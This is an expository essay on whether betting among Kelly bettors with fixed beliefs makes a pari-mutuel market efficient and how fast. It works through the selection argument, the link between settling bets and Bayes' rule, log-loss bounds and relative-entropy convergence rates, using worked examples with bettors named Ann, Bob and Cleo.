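# Does betting among forecasters make a market efficient, and how fast?

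## The betting market and what it means for it to be efficient

A betting market lets people stake money on an uncertain event, and the odds at which their stakes balance imply a probability. If a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains trades at 60 cents, the implied chance of rain is 60 per cent. Economists call a market efficient when nobody can make an excess profit at its prices. According to an old explanation, a market can become efficient even if some participants forecast badly and none of them learn. Those who forecast badly lose their money to those who forecast well, the good forecasters then have more to bet with, and the price moves towards what they believe.

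### The selection argument

The argument began with firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) proposed that economists stop assuming that firms maximise profits and look instead at which firms last. Only profitable firms survive, whatever reasoning (if any) lay behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An onlooker who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though none of the travellers planned the trip.

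Two of Alchian's qualifications matter here. A firm's success depends on how it compares with its actual competitors, so a firm can succeed "even if all the competitors loaf". Luck can also look like skill for a very long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

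Milton Friedman applied similar reasoning to speculators in 1953, arguing that they can destabilise a price only if they tend to buy high and sell low, which loses money. In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, Fama (1965) described the traders on the other side, who are good at estimating what a share is worth. They sell when its price rises too high, and may stop a bubble before it gets going. He added that their effect probably depends more on their resources than on their number, and that one well-informed, well-funded specialist in each security might be enough.

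Fama said little about how the specialist becomes wealthy, so Blume and Easley (2007), in their history of the debate, *Market Competition and Selection*, treat his version as indirect and credit Paul Cootner with an early, clear statement of the argument. Cootner wrote in 1964 that if some traders forecast consistently better than average, they "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight".

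De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) were not persuaded. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, they pointed out that a well-informed trader who must sell soon has reason to bet cautiously, because other traders' mistakes may grow before the sale. In their model, traders who overestimate returns can even earn a higher expected return than well-informed traders, because they hold more of a risk that they themselves create. Blume and Easley answer that survival over many rounds depends on how fast a trader's wealth compounds, and a strategy with a high expected return can compound badly.

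Cootner's sentence describes a process, and one can write the process down and see where it goes.

### A pool of bettors

*The Reality Game* (Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd, 2009) models betting on a repeated coin toss, or any repeated event with two outcomes, here called Yes and No. In each round, every bettor divides all their money between the two outcomes. The house then pays the whole pot to those who backed the winning outcome, in proportion to their stakes on it. This is the pari-mutuel system used at racetracks, but without the track's cut. No money enters or leaves, so we can set total wealth to one and write w_i for bettor i's share.

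The bettors never change their beliefs, so one who starts out thinking that Yes has a 0.8 chance still thinks so whatever the coin does. That is a foolish way to behave, but it means that any improvement in the price must come from money changing hands.

Forecasters who stake their whole wealth in a round risk losing all of it only if they put it all on one outcome. Suppose that a share p of all the money is on Yes. A unit staked on Yes then returns 1/p if Yes occurs, and a unit staked on No returns 1/(1−p) if No occurs. Someone who divides their money between Yes and No in the proportions p and 1−p gets exactly their money back either way, as if they hadn't bet. They risk losing money only if their proportions differ from the market's.

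A bettor who wants the highest expected profit puts everything on whichever outcome looks underpriced. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) note in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that this bettor's chance of bankruptcy approaches one as the bets go on, while a bettor who always stakes the same small sum avoids ruin but forgoes compound growth. John Kelly's 1956 rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which is the same as maximising the growth rate of wealth. In the limit of many bets, a Kelly bettor ends up richer, with probability one, than an otherwise identical bettor who follows another rule.

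In the pool Kelly's rule takes a simple form. Let a bettor with belief s put a fraction x of their wealth on Yes. Their wealth multiplies by x/p if Yes occurs and by (1−x)/(1−p) if No occurs, so the expected logarithm, by the bettor's own lights, is

s ln(x/p) + (1−s) ln((1−x)/(1−p)).

The derivative with respect to x is s/x − (1−s)/(1−x), which is zero at x = s, regardless of the price. Someone who believes Yes has probability 0.8 therefore puts 80 per cent on Yes whatever the odds. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) write in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that a bettor should "bet its beliefs". The derivation assumes that bettors ignore the effect of their own stakes on the odds. This is a mild assumption with hundreds of small bettors. It is hard to justify with only two, but it is convenient for examples.

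The price follows at once. Bettor i puts w_i × s_i on Yes, and the share of all money on Yes is the sum of these amounts:

p = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_N s_N.

So the market price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Fama's hunch about resources is exactly right in this model, since the formula doesn't include the number of people who hold a belief. Beygelzimer and colleagues reach the same price in a market where people instead buy and sell contracts and keep the rest of their wealth in cash. In that market, a Kelly bettor whose belief s is above the price p spends a fraction (s−p)/(1−p) of their wealth on Yes contracts, and one whose belief is below the price spends (p−s)/p on No contracts. Their gains and losses are the same as in the pool.

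Suppose Ann and Bob each hold half the money in a market. Ann believes Yes has a chance of 0.8, and Bob believes 0.4. Ann puts 0.40 on Yes and 0.10 on No, while Bob puts 0.20 on Yes and 0.30 on No. Together they put 0.60 of the money on Yes, so the price is 0.6, halfway between their beliefs. If Yes occurs, Ann's share of the wealth rises to 0.667, and if No occurs, it falls to 0.25. In the contract version, Ann stakes half her wealth on Yes, Bob stakes a third of his on No, and the winner takes both stakes. The next section shows that these transfers follow Bayes' rule.

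### What a better-informed bettor could earn

Now suppose the coin is fair, so the true probability q is 0.5. Ann and Bob are both wrong, and so is the price. A natural measure of the price's error is how much someone who knows q could gain by betting at that price.

Call her Cleo. She knows that q is 0.5, and she has so little money that her stakes do not move the price. Kelly's rule has her put half her money on each outcome. If Yes occurs, her wealth multiplies by 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, and if No occurs, by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Her expected logarithmic gain is

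½ ln(0.833) + ½ ln(1.25) ≈ 0.020

per round, a growth rate at which money doubles in about 34 rounds. She could have put everything on No instead. That bet has an expected profit of 25 per cent a round, against about 4 per cent for the even split, but her chance of having any money left after ten rounds would be one in 1,024.

The general form of Cleo's gain is a standard quantity from information theory. The relative entropy of a belief s, measured from the true probability q, is

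D(q||s) = q ln(q/s) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−s)).

D(q||s) is zero when s equals q and positive otherwise. Replacing the belief s with the price p gives D(q||p), the growth rate of a bettor in Cleo's position, which here is D(0.5||0.6), or 0.020. Cherkashin and colleagues define the market's inefficiency as this growth rate. They make the informed bettor tiny so that she can plan one round at a time and does not disturb the market whose inefficiency her profit measures.

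Relative entropy also determines how the other bettors fare. A bettor with belief s has an expected logarithmic gain of q ln(s/p) + (1−q) ln((1−s)/(1−p)), which equals D(q||p) − D(q||s). So a bettor's expected log wealth grows when their belief is closer to the truth than the price is, as measured by relative entropy. Ann's belief has a relative entropy of 0.223, and at a price of 0.6 her expected log wealth falls by 0.203 a round. Bob's belief of 0.4 is as far from 0.5 as the price is, so he breaks even on this measure. Alchian's point about competitors applies here too, since Bob can be wrong without losing ground as long as he is no further from the truth than the price is.

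When the price is near the truth, inefficiency shrinks with the square of the price's error, roughly as (p−q)²/(2q(1−q)). A price of 0.55 instead of 0.6 halves the error and cuts Cleo's gain to a quarter, about 0.005 a round. Profits therefore shrink faster than errors do, and a market can look efficient when judged by profits while its price is still noticeably off. At the other extreme, relative entropy is infinite when a bettor puts nothing on an outcome that can happen. That bettor will sooner or later lose everything and, as Easley and colleagues observe, cannot recover.

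This test is stricter than Fama's. He wrote that, for a trader's purposes, a market is efficient if nobody can use past prices to do better than buying and holding. He accepted that superior analysts could keep earning more than other people, because news keeps changing what a share is worth and somebody has to interpret it first. In the pool, the same coin is tossed every time, so there is no news to interpret, and the market is efficient only if even a bettor who knows the true odds can't expect to profit.

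### Four things "convergence" can mean

When people say that betting makes a market converge, they may mean that the wealth ends up with one bettor, that the price settles down, that the price comes to equal the true probability, or that no profit is left for anyone in Cleo's position. These meanings are easy to confuse, as in the traditional selection argument that the good forecasters get the money, therefore the price is right, and therefore nobody can beat it.

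Selection can finish without making the price more accurate, as the example of Ann and Bob shows. Bob's belief is closer to the truth than Ann's, and over enough rounds he ends up with practically all the money, for a reason given in a later section. The price settles at his belief, 0.4, which is as far below the true probability as the starting price was above it. Cleo's growth rate is then D(0.5||0.4), or 0.020 a round, the same as before Ann lost anything. If Ann had held a quarter of the money at some point, the price would have been 0.5 and Cleo would have had nothing to gain, but after the next toss it would have moved to 0.56 or 0.44.

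In a pool without fees, there is no profit to be made only when the price is correct, because D(q||p) is zero only when p equals q. With fees, a price can offer no profit even when informed bettors know it is wrong. Suppose the house kept a fifth of the pot and the price of Yes on a fair coin were 0.6. A unit on No would return 2 instead of 2.5, so it would only break even on average, and a unit on Yes would lose money on average. Fama gives a similar example of a share that rises by a tiny amount one day and falls by the same amount the next. Its price is perfectly predictable, but trading costs would cancel any gain from predicting it.

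Bettors in the pool also lose influence as they lose wealth, since someone with a thousandth of the money can shift the price by a thousandth at most. This need not be true of other markets. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) studies a share that pays a single dividend at a distant date. A trader with mistaken beliefs bets on very unlikely states of the economy, and some of those states, especially the disastrous ones, weigh heavily in today's price. In one numerical case, with a quarter of the time to the dividend gone, the trader with correct beliefs almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth. Yet over a wide range of conditions the share is about five times as volatile as it would be with only one kind of trader. Friedman's speculators could therefore lose nearly all their wealth and still affect prices for a long time.

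Later sections give other cases in which a market converges in one sense but not in another. For instance, the price may converge to the truth while several forecasters who learn share the wealth indefinitely, and bettors who stake only part of their wealth may keep the price fluctuating.

### Two senses of "subjective"

Ann's 0.8 is subjective in the everyday sense. It is her opinion about a coin whose chance is 0.5 whatever she thinks. Every belief in the pool is subjective in this way, including Cleo's correct one.

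Cherkashin and colleagues use the word differently, for games in which people's beliefs help determine the outcome through the money staked on them. For example, a jockey on a strongly favoured horse may be able to earn more by secretly betting on the second favourite and losing on purpose, so the horse's real chances get worse as it becomes more popular. Belief can also improve the chances of success, as when investors give money to a company they expect to succeed, and the money may help it do so. John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which each judge tries to guess which contestant the other judges will vote for, is an intermediate case because opinion decides who wins the vote but, as Cherkashin and colleagues remark, does not make any of the contestants more beautiful.

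In an objective game, q does not depend on the bets. In a purely subjective game, q equals p, so if 60 per cent of the money is on Yes, Yes has a chance of 0.6. Many real cases presumably lie between the two, and a later section describes them with the reality map, a function that links the money on an outcome to its chance of happening.

Because of this difference, efficiency in a purely subjective game doesn't show that betting has moved money to better forecasters. If Ann and Bob place the same opening bets as before in such a game, the price is 0.6 and the true probability is now also 0.6, so Cleo's growth rate is D(0.6||0.6), which is zero. The market is perfectly efficient before the first toss, even though neither Ann nor Bob believes the probability is 0.6 and no money has yet moved from a worse forecaster to a better one. After the toss, the price goes to 0.667 or 0.5, the true probability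 changes with it, and Cleo still has nothing to gain.

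## Why settling the bets is the same as Bayes' rule

Bettor i stakes w_i × s_i on Yes at a return of 1/p per unit, and so ends a round in which Yes occurs with a wealth share of

w_i × s_i / p.

If No occurs instead, the new share is w_i × (1−s_i)/(1−p). In both cases, settlement multiplies each bettor's wealth share by the probability they gave the actual outcome and divides it by the market's price for that outcome. A bettor's share grows if their probability was higher than the price and shrinks if it was lower. The shares still sum to one because the price is the sum of the terms w_i × s_i.

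This is also how Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses when evidence arrives. Take an observer, Dora, who never bets. She knows that the coin is one of two kinds, and thinks it equally likely that its chance of Yes is 0.8 or 0.4. Her probability for Yes is therefore 0.6. If Yes occurs, Bayes' rule has her multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to Yes, and divide by 0.6. She now gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.667 and the second 0.333, which are Ann's and Bob's shares of the money after the same toss. With any number of hypotheses, the rule is

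P(i given Yes) = P(i) × s_i / (P(1) s_1 + P(2) s_2 + … + P(N) s_N),

and the terms pair off with those of the pool.

| In the pool | In Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Wealth share before the toss | Prior probability of hypothesis i |
| Bettor i's belief, s_i | Hypothesis i, that Yes has probability s_i |
| Market price, p | Predictive probability of Yes, averaged over the hypotheses |
| Wealth share after the toss | Posterior probability of hypothesis i |

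Cherkashin and colleagues credit the observation to Cover and Thomas's 1991 textbook on information theory and to Blume and Easley's 1993 work. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) write that "the market is a Bayesian learner," even though none of the traders in their example learns anything.

### Six rounds with Ann and Bob

Ann (0.8) and Bob (0.4) again start with half the money each. The table continues past the first toss, in a run that begins with Yes.

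| Round | Price of Yes | Outcome | Ann's share afterwards | Bob's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | Yes | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | No | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.560 | Yes | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 0.629 | No | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 0.523 | No | 0.129 | 0.871 |
| 6 | 0.452 | Yes | 0.229 | 0.771 |

The seventh round opens at a price of 0.491. The price has varied by more than twenty percentage points, although neither bettor has changed their mind.

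We can get the last row more quickly by tracking the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's. The price divides both shares, so it cancels in the ratio. Each Yes doubles the ratio (0.8/0.4) and each No cuts it to a third (0.2/0.6), so three of each, in any order, leave it at 8/27. Each pair of one Yes and one No cuts the ratio by a third, so on a fair coin Ann eventually loses nearly everything. We calculate how fast in the next section.

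The likeness to Bayes' rule also explains why price changes can look unpredictable even when the price is wrong. At the opening price of 0.6, the next price will be 0.667 or 0.5. Someone who takes 0.6 to be the true chance of Yes expects the next price to be 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is 0.6 again. Dora is in the same position, since a Bayesian can't expect her own opinion to shift in a particular direction. Cleo, who knows that the coin is fair, expects the next price to be 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.583, so she sees a downward drift that the market's own odds do not imply.

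### Bets that are still open

Ann and Bob settle after every toss, but a bet on an election may stay open for months while forecasts change. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, extends the match with Bayes' rule to bettors who already hold bets. The formula uses the current market value of everything a bettor holds in place of the prior and is otherwise unchanged.

In Beuoy's example, two modellers with 50 dollars each bet on a basketball game. For the four quarters, the first gives the home team chances of 80, 50, 50 and 80 per cent, and the second gives 50, 50, 80 and 80. The opening price is 65 per cent. After one quarter the first modeller comes down to 50 per cent, so the two agree, the price is 50 per cent, and the first modeller's holdings are worth 45 dollars. By the end the second modeller has gained 9.45 dollars, whichever team wins, because bets between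 Kelly bettors cancel out once they agree. A plain average of the four forecasts' scores rates the two modellers equally, but the betting contest favours the one who moved first. The evidence here is partly the bettors' own later opinions, so a modeller who was right to say 80 per cent at the start and then lost confidence would also lose money.

Beuoy also simulated a game resembling volleyball and had a correct model bet against an incorrect one in each of 110 pairings. After one game, comparing bankrolls was hardly better than comparing average scores for identifying the correct model. After 50 games, with winnings carried over, bankrolls worked at least as well as average scores in all but two pairings.

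### A hundred bettors and a Beta curve

With two bettors there are only two hypotheses. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a hundred Kelly bettors betting on a fair coin, each with an equal share of the money and a fixed belief drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds Yes had occurred ten times, and a plot of wealth against belief peaked near 2/3. The plot matched a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6, which is what Bayes' rule gives someone who starts out thinking every value of q is equally likely and then sees ten Yeses and five Noes.

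After ten Yeses and five Noes, the wealth of a bettor with belief s has been multiplied by s ten times and by 1−s five times. Everyone's wealth has also been divided by the same prices, so wealth is proportional to s^10 (1−s)^5, which has the same shape as the Beta(11, 6) curve. The only random parts are the outcomes and the hundred bettors' beliefs. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the proportion of Yeses so far, much as a statistician's estimate would.

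The hundred bettors' beliefs were spread evenly, so the market opened at a price of about 0.5, where Cleo would have had almost nothing to gain by betting on a fair coin. After round 15, the price was about 0.65, since the average of a Beta(11, 6) distribution is 11/17. At that price, her growth rate would have been about 0.045 a round, more than twice what it was at Ann and Bob's opening price. The price had moved correctly in response to the evidence, but the market had become less efficient because the evidence was a run of luck. By then, a bettor who believed exactly 0.5 held less than half as much money as one who believed 2/3.

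### The market against its best forecaster

So far the match with Bayes' rule describes how wealth moves. It also leads to a guarantee about the quality of the prices, which Beygelzimer and colleagues adapt from learning theory. Charge a forecaster ln(1/x) whenever something happens to which they gave probability x. This charge is the log loss. A forecast of 0.5 always costs 0.693, while a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.105 if it comes true and 2.303 if it does not. Let L be the total log loss of the market's prices over t rounds, L_i the total for bettor i, and w_i bettor i's share at the start. Then, for every bettor,

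L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

The proof takes three steps.

1. In each round, settlement multiplies bettor i's wealth by the probability they gave to the outcome, divided by the market's. After t rounds their share is therefore w_i × e^(L − L_i).
2. Nobody can hold more than all the money, so this share is at most one.
3. Taking logarithms gives ln(w_i) + L − L_i ≤ 0, which is the bound.

The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, because the argument doesn't assume a true probability. It holds even if the coin changes from day to day, or if an opponent studies the bets and then picks the outcome that is worst for the market. It also holds if the bettors revise their forecasts between rounds, which matters for the later section on forecasters who learn.

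If a hundred bettors start with equal money, ln(1/w_i) is 4.6, so the market's total loss can exceed the best bettor's by at most 4.6, however long the betting lasts. Forecasting 0.5 for seven rounds produces a larger loss than that. Even if a bettor starts with a millionth of the money, the market's total loss can exceed that bettor's by at most 13.8.

In the six rounds above, Bob's total loss is 4.28 and the market's is 4.72. The gap of 0.43 is within the limit of ln 2, or 0.69, and equals the logarithm of the factor by which Bob's share of the wealth grew, from 0.5 to 0.771.

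Over a whole sequence, the market price never beats the bettor who turns out to have been best. Since the shares always sum to one, at least one bettor finishes with no less than the share they started with, and that bettor's total loss is no greater than the market's. The price can still beat most bettors, and it can beat any bettor picked in advance.

We can conclude little about efficiency from this if none of the bettors is any good, because the market may then match its best forecaster and still leave Cleo a steady profit. But if one of the hundred knows q, Cleo makes the same bets as that person, whose wealth can grow at most a hundredfold before they own everything. So Cleo's wealth can't grow more than a hundredfold either, even if she bets forever.

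### Markets of models

Machine learning researchers often combine the predictions of several models, and a betting pool is one way to do it. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, showed that markets can reproduce several standard methods of combining models, depending on the bettors' utility functions. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, then worked out how the models' wealth changes, and showed that it follows Bayes' rule when the models have logarithmic utility.

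Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, extend the result to language models. Each model reports a prediction and stakes money on it, and the combined forecast weights each prediction by its stake. If the models report honestly and always stake their full budgets, those budgets equal the Bayesian posterior probabilities, and the log-loss bound against the best single model follows as before. Luo and colleagues also interpret a model's profit on a question as its stake times the rate at which a larger stake would have reduced the combined forecast's log loss.

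This result assumes that forecasters report honestly. Luo and colleagues compare it with an earlier betting scheme that gives forecasters a reason to do so. Under that scheme's guarantee, the shortfall against the best forecaster can grow with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas here it stays below a constant.

Their theorem is stated for the best fixed mixture of models as well as the best single one, but Ann and Bob are a counterexample to the part about mixtures. If Ann always held a quarter of the money, the price would always be 0.5, and its total loss over 300 Yeses and 300 Noes would be 415.9. Bob's total loss is 428.1, and the market, which can't beat its best bettor, ends at 428.8. The market's loss is therefore about 13 more than the fixed mixture's, while the theorem's limit is 0.69, and the gap keeps growing.

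Storkey and colleagues recognized that Bayes' rule is suited to finding which one of several hypotheses is right. When the best forecast is a blend, the rule still moves toward a single hypothesis. They describe a different payment scheme, in which the models spread their money equally over all the cases in a data set, bet on them at once, then repeat with the proceeds. If Ann and Bob did this with a record that was half Yes and half No, her share would fall from 0.5 to 0.458, then 0.424, and eventually approach 0.25, while the price would approach 0.5. This works for training models on a fixed data set, but there is no equivalent for a market that settles one event at a time.

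### Where the likeness ends

Dora chose her prior by thinking about the coin and judging the two hypotheses equally likely. The market's "prior" is the existing distribution of wealth, which may reflect inheritance or luck in some unrelated business. Blume and Easley say there is no reason for the opening average of beliefs to be correct. If Ann had started with 99 per cent of the money, Bob would have needed twelve Yeses and twelve Noes to overtake her. The term ln(1/w_i) in the bound measures how much such a start could worsen the market's forecasts. Designers of a contest among models can avoid the problem by setting the opening bankrolls themselves, and Beuoy suggests basing them on how credible each model seems beforehand.

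A hypothesis cannot win if no bettor holds it, so Ann and Bob's price settles at 0.4 even on a fair coin. A Bayesian has the same problem when none of the models under consideration is correct. In Easley and colleagues' analysis, the posterior then goes to whichever model is closest to the truth in relative entropy. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats selection among fixed types in a population as Bayesian updating, and this selection also cannot reach the best type if that type is absent.

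Finally, settlement matches Bayes' rule only if everyone bets their whole wealth in proportion to their beliefs, because settlement depends on what people stake rather than what they think. Suppose a bettor knows that the coin is fair, sees a price of 0.6 and puts everything on No. For that round, their bet has the same effect on the pool as one from someone certain of No. If Yes occurs, they lose all their money and their knowledge no longer influences the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a Kelly bettor may take the wealth of better forecasters who stake badly, and so make the price worse. A later section covers the milder case of people who bet only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends.

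Part of the result holds even when some bettors don't follow Kelly. In their simulations, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that wealth still moved according to Bayes' rule among the Kelly bettors, whatever the others did. Prices cancel in the ratio of two Kelly bettors' wealth, so the ratio depends only on their own beliefs and on what happened. Other people's bets can make both richer or poorer but can't change which one is ahead.

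## With a fixed true probability: who ends up with the wealth, and how fast

Prices cancel in the ratio of two Kelly bettors' wealth, so their beliefs and the true probability q alone determine which of them will win. In this section, q stays the same in every round, whatever anyone bets.

Take two bettors, i and j. Each Yes multiplies the ratio of i's wealth to j's by s_i/s_j, and each No multiplies it by (1−s_i)/(1−s_j). In logarithms the multiplications become additions, so the log ratio moves in independent random steps. The average step is

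q ln(s_i/s_j) + (1−q) ln((1−s_i)/(1−s_j)) = D(q||s_j) − D(q||s_i).

By the law of large numbers, the log ratio divided by the number of rounds approaches this difference with probability one. If i's belief is closer to q than j's, the difference is positive, so the ratio grows without limit and j's share of the wealth goes to zero. This holds for every pair of bettors, so the one whose belief is closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) gives this proof for two outcomes, and Easley and colleagues derive the same growth rate for any number of outcomes.

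On a fair coin, Ann's relative entropy exceeds Bob's by 0.203, so her wealth shrinks relative to his by about 18 per cent a round. If they start with equal wealth, he has 99 times as much as she does after about 23 rounds.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result in a live betting market of AI agents. These agents got information from sensors of differing quality, rather than holding fixed beliefs. The agent with the clean sensor finished with at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth in all five runs.

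### A few beliefs, one of them correct

Suppose that q is 0.55 and that two bettors start with equal money, one believing 0.55 and the other 0.50. The correct bettor's relative entropy is zero, so the log ratio grows by D(0.55||0.50), or about 0.005 a round. For the wealth ratio to reach 99 to 1, the log ratio has to rise by ln 99, or 4.6, which takes about 900 rounds. Every 460 rounds after that cut the loser's share to about a tenth.

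Individual runs can differ greatly from this average pace because of luck. In any one round the log ratio moves up or down by about 0.1, twenty times the average step. The bettor who believes 0.50 is still ahead in about 31 per cent of runs after 100 rounds, and in about 7 per cent after 900.

Small errors also last much longer than large ones, because relative entropy shrinks with the square of the error. If the wrong bettor had believed 0.54 instead of 0.50, reaching 99 to 1 would take about 23,000 rounds. Easley and colleagues estimate that a bettor whose belief is off by ε survives for roughly 1/ε² rounds against a competitor who knows the true probability.

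The market opens at a price of 0.525, where Cleo, the tiny bettor who knows q, can grow her money by 0.0013 a round. When the wealth ratio reaches 99 to 1, the price is 0.5495 and her growth rate is 0.0000005. Her growth rate has fallen by a factor of 2,500 while the losing bettor's share of the wealth has fallen by a factor of 50, because her growth rate depends on the square of the price's error. Average inefficiency over many runs, which Cherkashin and colleagues measure in their simulations, falls more slowly because the average comes mostly from the few runs in which the wrong bettor is still ahead. It still falls exponentially, at roughly 0.00125 a round.

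### Every belief at once

Now imagine so many bettors that every belief between 0 and 1 has somebody behind it, all with equal money. After m Yeses in t rounds, wealth follows the Beta curve from the previous section, and the price is the average of that curve:

p = (m+1)/(t+2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace derived by what we would now call a Bayesian argument (Mourtada, 2025, *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*). When t is large, the price is close to m/t, the proportion of Yeses so far. Cleo's expected profit then follows in three steps.

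1. The proportion m/t has mean q and variance q(1−q)/t, so the expected squared error of the price is about q(1−q)/t.
2. Near the truth, inefficiency is about (p−q)²/(2q(1−q)).
3. Putting the first expression into the second cancels q(1−q) and leaves an expected inefficiency of about 1/(2t).

Cleo's expected growth rate is therefore about 0.005 after 100 rounds and 0.0005 after 1,000, for any q not too close to 0 or 1. Each tenfold reduction requires ten times as many rounds in total. In the two-bettor market, a tenfold reduction in a typical run takes about 230 more rounds, however long the betting has already lasted.

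Individual runs vary a lot around this average. Mourtada gives the limiting distribution of the inefficiency when the forecast is simply the proportion of Yeses so far, and the same distribution applies to the market price. For large t, 2t times the inefficiency behaves like a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom (the square of a standard normal variable). After 1,000 rounds, half of all runs have an inefficiency below 0.00023, but one in twenty is above 0.0019. Mourtada also quotes a bound on the expected inefficiency that holds for every q. With two outcomes, it is ln(1 + 1/(t+1)), or about 1/t. The market reaches this bound if Yes is impossible, because after t Noes the price of Yes is 1/(t+2), and Cleo, who puts everything on No, earns exactly the maximum the bound allows.

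Cherkashin and colleagues derive the same power law by tracking the wealth curve, which approaches a normal curve with variance p(1−p)/t. As the curve narrows, the price change after each outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In their simulation of 3,000 bettors with evenly spaced beliefs betting on a fair coin, the inefficiency fell as t to the power −0.99.

Extra bettors slow the market down because some of them are closer to the truth, and these take longer to lose their money. On a fair coin, a correct bettor needs about 225 rounds to get 99 to 1 ahead of a rival whose probability is off by 0.1, 23,000 rounds if the rival is off by 0.01, and 2.3 million if off by 0.001. With only a few beliefs in the market, the price error shrinks exponentially once the rival nearest the truth is clearly losing. With every belief present, there is no nearest rival. After t rounds, bettors within about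 1/√t of the truth have not yet lost much to those who are closer still, and luck decides which of them hold most of the money. The price error is therefore roughly 1/√t, and profits, which scale with the square of that error, are roughly 1/t.

The price approaches q faster when a bettor who knows q has a substantial stake, even against a crowd like this. Suppose that bettor starts with half the money, and people of every other belief share the other half. In a typical run, the crowd's combined share falls only as 1/√t, but its average belief is also off by about 1/√t. The price error is the product of the two, about 1/t, so Cleo's growth rate falls as 1/t², which is much faster than 1/(2t) but still not exponential.

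Real markets have a finite number of bettors, so the power law eventually breaks down. Cherkashin and colleagues point out that this happens once the winning bettor and those with neighbouring beliefs hold all the wealth. On a fair coin, this point comes when the width of the wealth curve, 0.5/√t after t rounds, has shrunk to the gap between neighbouring beliefs. That takes about two million rounds with 3,000 bettors whose beliefs are evenly spaced, and about 2,500 rounds with a hundred.

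The simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, with a hundred random beliefs and 150 rounds, stopped long before that point. They describe the price as converging to the true frequency, which fits what they saw. With more rounds, though, one bettor would eventually have taken everything, and the price would have stayed slightly wrong because the nearest of a hundred random beliefs is off by about 0.005 on average. An error of that size is worth about 0.00005 a round to Cleo, enough to double her money in 14,000 rounds.

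According to *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025), Braess and Sauer showed in 2004 that, for large samples, no method of estimating an unknown probability from past outcomes can guarantee an expected relative entropy smaller than 1/(2t) for every q. So when a market starts with money on every belief, its price approaches the true probability about as fast as a good statistician's estimate would. The price converges faster in the market with one correct bettor because that bettor has the true probability from the start.

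Cleo's total winnings also differ between the two markets. In the two-bettor market, the log-loss bound means she can never more than double her money. With every belief present, her expected log gains over t rounds add up to about ½ ln t, so her wealth grows without limit, roughly as the square root of t. If the coin is fair and has come up Yes exactly half the time, her money has multiplied by 8 after 100 rounds and by 80 after 10,000. Easley and colleagues give the learning rate for a continuum of beliefs as (log t)/t, which is the same total averaged over all rounds, including the early ones when the price was worst.

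### Nobody is right

Kets and colleagues work through an example in which one bettor puts the probability at 0.3, another puts it at 0.8, and the true probability is 0.6. The relative entropy between the true probability and the bettor's belief is 0.192 for the first bettor and 0.105 for the second. The second bettor's belief is closer to the truth by this measure, so that bettor ends up with the wealth. If the two start with equal wealth, the second has 99 times as much as the first after about 53 rounds.

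| Share held by the 0.8 bettor | Price of Yes | Cleo's growth rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.023 |
| 0.99 | 0.795 | 0.099 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.105 |

Cleo needs about 136 rounds to double her money at the opening price but fewer than seven at the final price. By this measure, the market has become about twenty times less efficient, even though the more accurate bettor has won, as expected from the selection argument.

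The 0.8 bettor wins only if the true probability is above 0.561. This threshold is above 0.55, the midpoint of the two beliefs, because relative entropy penalises extreme forecasts more heavily, and 0.8 is more extreme than 0.3. When Kets and colleagues simulated the market at different true probabilities, with 100,000 rounds in each run, the winner changed at about 0.56. Adding a third bettor who believes 0.5 reduces the loss of efficiency but doesn't prevent it. With a true probability of 0.6 and equal starting wealth, this bettor ends up with all the wealth, and inefficiency rises from 0.009 to 0.020.

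The price has to pass the correct value of 0.6 on its way from 0.55 to 0.8, but it can't stay there, just as Ann and Bob's price couldn't stay at 0.5. The next outcome moves it to 0.7 or 0.45, and the log ratio keeps drifting towards the 0.8 bettor at the same average rate.

Once the price is above 0.6, No is underpriced, and the 0.3 bettor is the one backing it. Near a price of 0.8, the 0.3 bettor's wealth multiplies by 0.375 after a Yes and by 3.5 after a No. That is an expected profit of 62.5 per cent a round! The expected log of their wealth nevertheless falls by 0.087 a round, and they lose practically everything. They are right that the price is too high, but they bet as if the chance of Yes were 0.3, and those stakes are far too large when it is really 0.6. (A later section returns to the same pair when they stake only part of their wealth, and the result is very different.)

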